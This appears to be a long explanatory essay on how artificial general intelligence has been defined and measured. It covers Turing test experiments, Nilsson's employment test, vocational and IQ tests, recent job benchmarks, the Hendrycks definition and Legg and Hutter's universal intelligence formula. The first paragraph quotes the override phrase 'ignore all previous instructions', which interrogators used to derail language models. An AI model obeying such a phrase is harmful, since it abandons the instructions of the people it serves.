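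Asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify the machine, a finding that bears directly on Kapor's argument. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can imitate such answers fairly easily because they were trained on a great deal of text about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. People have evidently written down more of this knowledge than Kapor supposed, or at least enough to convince an amateur interrogator for five minutes. The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or used known tricks for derailing language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. It is unclear whether these tactics caused their success or whether more skilful interrogators happened to choose them.

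### Why the bet is still open

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games, which is strange evidence that it was indistinguishable from a person. If they had found no difference, they would have been right half the time. They were right 27% of the time, so something in the conversations did separate GPT-4.5 from a person, and most interrogators drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 73% of games.

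*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that when judges score below chance, as they did against GPT-4 in an earlier experiment, the experimenters have not run the test properly. This claim is too strong, because judges can hold mistaken beliefs about machines even in a sound experiment. But such a result may not last once judges learn what the machines are like. The paper also objects that prompts written for deception show only that a model can pass "a very simple version of the Turing test", one in which the human judges do badly.

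The bet's version is more complicated because its interviews are twenty-four times as long as the games in the first two studies, and its committee can look for judges who know how to expose a language model. Longer games helped interrogators against LLaMa, but not across all the systems together. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a further study in which all 396 games lasted a full fifteen minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 alongside LLaMa. According to UC San Diego's account, models could still pass as human in the longer conversations. A two-hour interview with a determined expert would still be a different test. But neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who would be a good interrogator, so it is not obvious whom the committee should pick.

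Other researchers have extended the method beyond conversation. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino et al., October 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words, estimating colours and predicting where a person will look. The study involved 72,191 tests, with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. It reports that machines are getting closer to people, but the tests still measure resemblance to people, not how well a system performs.

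On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 forecasters together gave Kurzweil an 85% probability of winning the bet. Bergen, whose results help Kurzweil's case, thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". If so, Kurzweil could win under the agreed rules, but his win would not show what those rules state it would.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson asked whether a machine could do the useful things that people do. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel groups Nilsson's test with the conversation test as pragmatic, because both define the goal by comparison with people, but notes that Nilsson had no interest in whether a machine could fool anyone.

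Nilsson proposed the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, published in *AI Magazine* in 2005. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so it allows partial credit, unlike a pass-or-fail Turing test. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the central passage.

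In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) picked twenty-two example jobs from America's Job Bank, which he said had more than 1,500 entries. Some are mainly desk work: computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, financial examiner, geographer, library assistant, receptionist, meeting planner, and procurement and sales engineer. Others are manual: dishwasher, housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm or nursery worker, small-engine repairer, machine assembler and hand packer. The rest depend heavily on dealing with people, such as home health aide, retail salesperson, security guard, tour guide, lodging manager, and marriage and family counsellor.

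The list includes physical work, which many later definitions of AGI left out. A machine that could talk like a counsellor and write code like a programmer would still score nothing for the dishwasher's job. Conversation also matters more in some of these jobs than in others. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed. That is close to what a receptionist's employer might want, but it has little to do with mending a lawnmower.

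Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that people do every job on the list. The answer works if "people" means the whole workforce. But no individual does all 1,500 jobs on the list, which include geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. The test therefore requires much more than any one person can do, and Nilsson's reply does not address this difference.

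Nilsson (2010) reports that Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who also argued against the Turing test as a measure of progress, objected to the goal of human-level AI itself. They pointed out that programs already outperformed people in many areas and that human thinking was not in short supply. Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than human workers, however many people there are, and that scientists would keep building models of the mind to understand it. The economic argument explains why he chose paid work as the test, but it supports building cheap specialised machines just as well as general ones.

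### From jobs automated to jobs that could be

As first stated, the test is about jobs that people ordinarily do, so the score can leave out jobs that machines have taken over completely. Suppose machines take over 200 of 1,000 jobs and nobody is employed in them any more. If the list includes only jobs people still do, it shrinks to 800. Machines do none of those, so the score is zero.

Nilsson saw a related problem with the test. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that many present jobs would probably disappear, "just as manufacturing buggy whips did", so he proposed testing whether machines have the *capability* to do a job, whether or not anyone has automated it. This version also separates what a machine can do from the reasons an employer may have for not using it, such as low wages, the law, or customers who prefer a person.

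A claim that machines *could* do a job is harder to check than a count of abandoned occupations in employment statistics, because it needs a trial, and someone must run the trial and decide what counts as acceptable work. An employer who replaces a cleaner with a machine makes that decision with money at stake, unlike a researcher who presents a demonstration video.

### One educable system

Nilsson argued that researchers should build "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than raise the score by automating one occupation after another. In 1995 he had called such tool-using systems "habile".

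Nilsson's practical argument was that nobody can list in advance everything a worker will have to do. In 1996 he set a challenge to build a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without returning to the factory. People in the building would know what the robot could sense and how it could move, and would ask it for whatever seemed reasonable. Since its builders could not foresee every request, it would have to plan for itself and learn new tasks from instruction, without further programming. Sponsors of his earlier robotics work had tended to ask exactly what the robot would do, and he found that the answer "general purpose" seldom satisfied those with a specific problem to solve.

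He also thought this route was more likely to succeed. He quoted Marvin Minsky's view that a learning system needs a graded series of problems, each solvable by building on methods from the earlier ones, and connected it with Turing's idea of educating a child machine. In his view, building in advanced abilities from the start had produced useful tools but no human-level AI.

The score reflects little of this. If a test covered 1,000 jobs, a laboratory with 600 separate programs, each able to do one job acceptably and nothing else, would score 60%. A laboratory with a single teachable system that could so far do 50 of the other jobs would score 5%, although only that system is the kind of machine Nilsson wanted.

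One possible fix is to give more weight to important jobs. Suppose the 1,000 jobs employ 10 million people. The 600 programs cover specialised occupations with 2,000 workers each, who earn $150,000 a year. The teachable system covers 50 common occupations with 100,000 workers each, who earn $30,000. The remaining 350 jobs employ 3.8 million people, who earn $50,000 on average.

| How jobs are counted | 600 separate programs | One teachable system |
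|---|---|---|
| Each job counts equally | 60% | 5% |
| By number of workers | 12% | 50% |
| By total wages | 35% | 29% |

Counting by workers reverses the order, and counting by wages reverses it again. All three are reasonable measures of economic importance, and Nilsson's wording, "the fraction of these jobs", suggests counting jobs. But none of them measures generality. If a third laboratory wrote 50 separate programs for the teachable system's 50 jobs, it would get the same scores as the teachable system under all three, because the score depends only on which jobs get done, not on how many systems do them.

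The difference between the 600 programs and the teachable system appears when the list of jobs changes. If 100 new jobs were added, and each laboratory's existing systems got the training a new employee would get, with no reprogramming, the 600 programs would do none of the new jobs. The teachable system might manage 30, which would be some evidence of its generality. Its learning speed matters too, because at two new jobs a week it would need 275 weeks, more than five years, to reach the 600 programs' original score, but at ten a week it would need about thirteen months. As with any test of potential, the examiner would have to fix the instruction and the time, and keep the new jobs secret until the machines were finished. Nilsson attached conditions much like these to his office robot, but not to his employment test.

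### Vocational exams

Muehlhauser favoured the employment test over the Loebner version of the Turing test, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and earning a university degree, all of which seemed easier to him. He suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and measuring how machines do. For a lorry driver, the exam could be the written and driving tests for a US commercial licence.

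A pass mark makes "acceptably" definite, so there is no need to argue about quality. Muehlhauser admitted that the test was a bit unfair, because he doubted that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. A machine could fail even if it knew far more occupations than anyone alive. He answered that many unusually able people could pass all or nearly all of the exams if they had a whole lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train itself much more quickly because it would have near-perfect memory, think faster and not need sleep.

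That answer preserves the link with human ability but changes its meaning. The standard is now a person with hundreds of lifetimes of study, so the machine shares with people the capacity to learn a trade, and the exams measure what it has learned so far. A machine that had just begun its training would fail nearly all the exams but might still be what Muehlhauser was looking for.

A machine he meant to exclude could also pass the exams. In the same essay, he denied that a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, would have general intelligence. Yet it would pass every exam on the list if its makers added a good program for each one. His example of the driverless car shows how this can happen. He wrote that in the 1960s he might have taken such a car as a sign that AGI had arrived, but Google relied on "cheats" such as mapping almost every road in advance.

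Exams written for people have another weakness as tests of machines. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that their designers assume every candidate has the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner can check a few difficult manoeuvres and assume that the candidate will recognise a child's ball rolling into the road, or understand a note taped to a warehouse door. With a machine, those abilities need testing too. Davis adds that a new technology often transforms a process instead of repeating what people did, so human-level performance may be a poor guide to how useful a system is. A dishwashing machine, for example, is useful even though it doesn't wash dishes the way a person does at a sink.

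### Measuring AI on paid work now

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 come closer to Nilsson's idea than anything available when he wrote. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals wrote its tasks from their own work, and each task asks for a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the model's version with a person's without being told which was which. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

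The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, produced very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems, so the figures are the first results in each series and do not show what AI can do at the end of 2026.

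The two scores were so far apart partly because the work differed. The freelance projects were typically longer and often required several kinds of file, such as drawings, audio and three-dimensional models, and a flaw in any one could spoil the result. A GDPval task comes with its materials and a clear request, and graders compare the model's work with one other attempt. A claim that AI can do a given percentage of paid work therefore means little unless we know the unit of work and the standard for accepting it.

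Both benchmarks test capability without waiting for employers to replace anyone, an approach Nilsson came to prefer. The Remote Labor Index also has a fairly direct equivalent of Nilsson's requirement that work be done "acceptably", and it can weight completed projects by their monetary value by adding up their prices. Because one model or agent attempts work from many occupations, a high score is harder to dismiss as the product of 600 separate programs.

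Neither benchmark measures the fraction of jobs a machine could do. A paralegal who drafts a good brief must also notice that a client has left something out, ask for the missing document and remember the case next month. Both benchmarks also leave out physical work, so they exclude about half of Nilsson's twenty-two examples, including the dishwasher and the home health aide.

These tests also do not show whether a system can learn a job. To test this, an examiner would have to choose an occupation new to the system, give the system the instruction an apprentice gets, and grade its work at the end. Choosing the occupation may be the hardest step when a model has been trained on much of what people have written about their work.

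## IQ tests and the psychologists' general factor

Psychologists had been measuring something they called general intelligence for about a century before AI researchers put the phrase in the name of a field. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single factor, *g*, explained the pattern. An IQ test estimates a person's *g* from about an hour of questions, which made IQ tests an obvious thing to try on machines.

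### Getting g from a table of correlations

In this made-up example, a large group of people take four tests. Each number is the correlation between two sets of scores. At 0, one score does not help predict the other, and at 1 it predicts the other perfectly.

| | Vocabulary | Patterns | Arithmetic | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Patterns | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
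| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

Every correlation is positive. Vocabulary also correlates more strongly than patterns with both arithmetic (0.48 against 0.42) and digit recall (0.40 against 0.35), each time in the ratio 8 to 7. In Spearman's theory, this happens because each score depends partly on g and partly on something specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their *loadings*, which are their correlations with g.

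Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 reproduce the whole table. Vocabulary and patterns, for example, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists can calculate the loadings from the table without observing g. The square of vocabulary's loading is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8.

Real scores never fit this exactly, so researchers look for the closest fit. Many use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. In the example, it captures 57%. For real sets of tests, it typically captures 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Krakauer adds that independently built sets of tests give g factors that correlate above 0.95, and that g strongly predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

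This is good evidence that the correlations are real and useful, but doesn't establish what causes them. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small processes and any two tests shared some of them. On Thomson's account, g is a summary of the scores, and no single power in the mind corresponds to it.

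On either account, g concerns differences between people, not the range of problems a mind can solve. James Flynn, an intelligence researcher, wrote in an essay for Cato Unbound that if one person outperforms another on one kind of demanding task, the advantage is likely to persist across many others. If everyone in the example gained ten points on every test, they could all solve more problems, but the correlations and loadings would not change. A group of identical geniuses would have no general factor, because their scores would not vary.

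IQ compares people with others of the same age, so a five-year-old can have a high IQ and still be able to solve far fewer problems than an adult with a low one. AGI researchers used "general" to refer to how many problems a system could solve.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner objected in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that a single number hides largely independent abilities. He listed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He relied less on test scores than on evidence such as brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest, and prodigies who excel at one thing. Defenders of g reply that several of his intelligences correlate when psychologists test them, and that some of the others are better called talents.

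Part of this dispute is about emphasis, since a hierarchy can include both a general factor and separate abilities. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed decades of factor studies and arranged the results in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. His work became part of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that nearly all major IQ tests now follow this theory.

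AGI researchers borrowed from both sides. Peter Voss said that the "general" in "artificial general intelligence" alluded to g. Pennachin and Goertzel used Gardner to argue that a general system would probably also have specialities, and the roadmap that AGI researchers began in 2009 contains a list of competencies much like his. Neither theory gave them a measure of breadth. Gardner's list comes closer, because researchers can check a machine against each item, but he drew it up to describe how human minds vary and break down.

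### A program that took IQ tests

In 2003 a computer program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the program, about 960 lines of Perl code that Pritika Sanghi wrote as an undergraduate project at Monash University. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests from a popular book by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two tests from the internet.

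The program used keywords to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type. For a number sequence, it checked whether the numbers went up by a fixed amount, changed by a fixed factor, or followed one of a few other patterns common in IQ tests. Another type of question asks for letters that finish one word and start the next, as "se" does for "wi" and "nt" (wise, sent). For these, the program tried entries from a list of 25,143 words until it found letters that fit.

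The program had no method for most other types of question, including pictures, odd-one-out questions and questions about directions. If such a question was multiple choice, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program the average mark for random guessing, such as a quarter of a mark for four options. They also retyped most of the questions in a form it could read, and a small change of wording could make it fail.

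The paper did not present its program as a generally intelligent machine. It said that some people might call the program intelligent, and offered the alternative that IQ tests are fairly easy to automate because giving one takes little intelligence. The examiner reads out fixed questions with known answers, whereas a judge in Turing's game can follow up on what the machine has just said. The program also lacked breadth, since it couldn't hold a conversation or learn a new type of question. Most of its competence came from what its programmers had noticed about IQ tests, which is that they keep using the same few formats.

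### Defining AI by every mental test

One could answer that the program had taken too few kinds of test. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence? Psychometric AI as an Answer*, proposed defining the whole field by tests. Their first version counts an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence. They thought this too narrow, so they defined "Psychometric AI" as the attempt to build systems that perform at least solidly on all such tests of intelligence *and mental ability*, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. One of these, the Torrance test, includes listing unusual uses for a tin can. Schimanski's doctoral thesis, *Psychometric AI* (2006), connected the approach with the question of how to tell when a system has reached human-level intelligence.

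Bringsjord and Schimanski were also building a robot, PERI, to take the tests. It had an arm, a camera and a speech system, and it could do the block-design part of a standard adult IQ test, in which a person arranges coloured blocks to match a picture. It also took only seconds to solve a harder four-cube puzzle that might take a clever person half an hour. Next, they planned to have it put jumbled pictures in order so that they tell a story.

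In a 1987 book, Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein objected that a machine taking an IQ test would need special preparation for each task. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski reply that this applies only to narrow tests. A broad test includes questions asked in ordinary conversation, such as why car tyres are made of rubber, and these are much harder to prepare for. The reply is fair as a point about tests, but it doesn't do much to defend their robot PERI, because they had written an algorithm specifically for block puzzles.

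If "all" means the tests that exist today, a team could write one program per test and combine them, but the result would be like the collection of specialised programs that most AGI researchers refused to call general. Bringsjord and Schimanski set themselves the more demanding challenge of building a robot that could do well on tests it had never seen. This requires breadth, but nobody can finish checking whether a machine meets the definition, so an examiner would have to settle for a sample of new tests.

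### Detterman's challenge and the reply

In February 2011 IBM's Watson, a system that answers general-knowledge questions, beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, responded in *A challenge to Watson* (2011). He offered to have researchers on human intelligence construct a unique set of tests for any computer and give it an actual IQ score.

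The challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers could give the computer data and then devise algorithms for organising it. At the second, they had to supply all the algorithms before the data, and the computer had to organise the data by itself, as people do. Only a computer that passed the second level would count as truly intelligent.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a toy program had in effect taken up the challenge eight years earlier. They even suggested that it came close to the second level, because it did well on tests it had not seen. This is generous, because although the particular questions were new to the program, its programmers had studied many IQ tests and written its rules to suit them.

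Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed with Detterman that IQ tests were a better way to evaluate machines than chess, quizzes or the Turing test. They also conceded that psychologists could easily assemble a set of tests that the average person would pass and a program would fail. But such a set would be a CAPTCHA, like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It would separate people from machines without necessarily measuring intelligence, because the psychologists would have picked questions that current machines couldn't answer, and would have to pick new ones each time machines improved.

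Their deeper objection is that a program's score does not support the inferences an examiner can usually draw from a person's score. Someone who scores 15 points above average on the vocabulary test in the made-up example will, on average, score 6 points above average on digit recall, if both tests use the usual IQ scale. That prediction depends on the correlation of 0.40, which comes from the people who took the tests. Sanghi and Dowe's program was not much like those people, so its success with number sequences is no reason to expect that it can follow a story. The inference can also fail for people, for example if someone has memorised the answers.

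Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that machines don't follow the human pattern, so an examiner can't rely even on the questions with the highest loadings on g. Computers are good at arithmetic, which has a fairly low loading in people, but simple programs also did well at completing series, which has a very high one. Reading distorted letters probably has a very low loading, since people do it without thinking, yet the machines of the time couldn't do it. One could even write a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right.

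Like vocational exams, IQ tests assume the abilities that nearly all adults share, because questions about them would not distinguish one adult from another. The general factor, g, is derived from correlations across a population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo saw no natural population of machines to test. They thought it "not clear at all" that machines had a general factor. They wanted tests whose difficulty was based on mathematics instead of human scores, though their own experience showed that such a test could still fail to measure intelligence. Hernández-Orallo had built one in the 1990s, and the Perl program scored slightly better on it than people did.

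### A definition of AGI from human psychology

The idea of testing machines on the whole range of human mental abilities returned in October 2025 with *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This sets a standard for both breadth and level, which the early phrases often did not distinguish. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not AI with the combined skill of all educated people, which avoids the main difficulty with Nilsson's list of jobs.

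They took the list of abilities from CHC theory, which one of them, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started with sixteen broad human abilities, left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and defined ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI.

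| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

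In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores for only these two models. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so its score of 57% is not an estimate of AI's level at the end of 2026.

The method avoids the worst problem with IQ scores. It tests both vocabulary and memory, so an examiner does not have to infer a machine's memory from its vocabulary. The examiner must still infer each ability from a sample of possible questions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and recommend rewording questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals.

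Factor analysis of human scores produced the definition's list of abilities, but not the equal weights or the rule that 100% is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this distinction and counts the adaptation of the tests to machines as another of the definition's design choices. The score is a simple sum over the list, and the general factor plays no part in it. In that respect the definition is closer to Gardner than to Spearman, although it leaves out Gardner's bodily intelligence, as its authors acknowledge.

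A sum can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing long-term memories, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues for a score that rewards balance across the abilities. The penalty for imbalance depends on the formula. With the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5 would get zero.

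How the tests are adapted can matter as much as the weights. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and has to work out the rule from being told whether each choice is right or wrong. The rule then changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues use this test as their example for one part of reasoning, worth 1%, on which GPT-5 scored zero. But Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh gave the same test to ten models, including GPT-5, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). The best of them matched or exceeded a small group of people when the cards were presented as text, but models did worse with pictures of the cards. A grader who says that a model has or lacks this ability should therefore say which version of the test it took.

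### Looking for a general factor among AI systems

Large language models now provide a population of machines that have taken the same tests, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo lacked. Krakauer treated each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, with many scores missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

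All the correlations between the five were positive, and the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than the 40–60% usual in people. Some of this is because later models tend to be better at everything, but even after Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure was 77%. In a larger 2024 study, which Krakauer cites, Ilić and Gignac put it at about 66% for 591 models. They preferred to say that the models showed general *achievement*, which is closer to acquired knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

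The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks the share fell because laboratories had stopped following the same approach and begun to specialise. But each period had only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the drop. A further fall to 64%, on four benchmarks, is based on four models. Krakauer saw signs of a second factor there but could not confirm it statistically.

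Krakauer concludes that AI is not developing towards AGI in the psychometric sense. The strength of the general factor shows how far models that are better at one thing are also better at others, so it can fall even as models become more capable. If every model answered every question correctly, the scores would not vary and the general factor would disappear, although these models could do more than any before them. Finding out how many things models can do requires a separate count.

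In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used far more data, covering six benchmarks and over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They compared several possible structures and settled on one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. However, many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, much as it would be if a psychologist tested thousands of close relatives.

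The answer to the question that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo left open in 2012 seems to be yes, at least for language models. A language model's good score on one benchmark is now some evidence that it will score well on another. But these models have similar designs and learned from much of the same text. The correlations would probably be weaker in a population that also included chess programs and Sanghi and Dowe's Perl script, and there is no natural rule for which systems to include.

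A general factor in machines also need not be the same as the one in people. Haznitrama and colleagues found one across 156 models, then compared ten models with eleven people on a memory game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and try not to reopen a box that must be empty. Low scores had different causes in the two groups. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the full record, but several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

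## Universal intelligence, a measure of generality with no human in it

An IQ score compares a person with other people, and the correlations between AI models' scores depend on which models are in the sample. Shane Legg, who may have suggested the field's name, and Marcus Hutter, who designed the theoretical program AIXI, wanted a measure that needed no comparison group. At IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, they developed a formula that scores anything that can act and receive information, including a person, a dog or a robot.

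### Seventy definitions and one sentence

Legg and Hutter began by collecting existing definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three common features. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

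Their wording is close to Goertzel's "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", a version of which is in the collection. But "a wide range" requires breadth, which "complex" did not. The definition doesn't mention particular abilities such as reasoning or planning, because Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities a system has, including some that people may lack.

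The psychologist Lewis Terman's definition of intelligence, the ability to think abstractly, is one on the list that does not fit. Legg and Hutter thought it merely moved the problem to defining abstract thought. They conceded that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct, and claimed only that some are more concise, precise and general than others.

### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the sentence into mathematics by defining each of its parts. The *agent* is the system under test, and the *environment* is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, the agent (π) is any rule that uses the history so far to set the probability of each possible next action. The environment (μ) is a similar rule for the next observation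 and reward.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The action is a guess of 0, 1 or 2, the observation is how the coins land, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing 2 is right 64% of the time, and an agent that keeps count will eventually switch to 2.

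The agent's success in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect to earn there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. If the coins are fair and a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, an agent that always guesses 1 has a V of 0.5.

This limit also addresses how long an agent may take to learn. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter did not want to fix one time scale, because for any time scale some task needs a longer one. Instead, the time scale for each environment depends on how that environment spreads its limited reward over time.

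Legg and Hutter then combine the agent's results in different environments. The formula covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including random ones such as the coin game. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure complexity by K, the *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, while a long random string has a high K because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

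An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit of K halves it. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. An intelligent agent should expect the simpler pattern, so a measure of intelligence should reward that expectation on average.

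A more intelligent player does better only on average, because expecting a simple pattern to continue is sometimes a mistake. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who gives a player $10 for every "yes" but will shoot the player for saying it in the thirteenth round. A clever player will have learned to say "yes" by then and will be shot, while one who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by luck.

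The whole formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An agent's *universal intelligence*, Υ (upsilon), is its expected reward in each environment μ, multiplied by that environment's weight and summed over all environments. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1.

### Two agents in two environments

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a K of 3 and a more complex one with a K of 10. Agent A does well in the simple one and badly in the complex one, while agent B is mediocre in the simple one and perfect in the complex one.

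| Environment | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (K = 3) | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1125 | 0.0625 |
| Complex (K = 10) | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A scores about 0.113 and B about 0.063, although B has mastered the complex environment. A's lead in the simple environment adds 0.05 to its score, while B's larger lead in the complex one adds less than 0.001.

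*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this bias towards simple environments. It points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, and argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a K of 100 or less. Any single complex environment clearly has little effect on the score. Their combined effect is less obviously small, because each extra bit halves the weight but also doubles the number of possible programs. B could catch up with A by repeating its lead in 57 environments of 10 bits, and there could be several hundred of them.

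The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. If the shortest description of chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add only about 10^(−301) to its score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. This learner picks the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random.

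They then improve the learner in two steps. If it remembers its last two turns, it can discover that alternating between "up" and "down" earns rewards in an environment that rewards change. If it also looks two rewards ahead, it will climb a playground slide, which earns nothing, to get the reward for sliding down. A version that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom, where resting earns a small reward. Each improvement generally raises the score, so at this level the formula agrees with common sense. It would presumably also rank the learner who needs a week to pick up chess above the program that only plays chess.

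Υ does not measure breadth by itself. An agent that is perfect in one 3-bit environment and earns nothing elsewhere scores 0.125, while one that is perfect in a hundred 10-bit environments and earns nothing elsewhere scores 0.098.

### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that could have produced its history so far, and weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it predicted that history. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI comes top because Hutter first devised a ranking of agents to fit it, and the formula for Υ grew out of that ranking.

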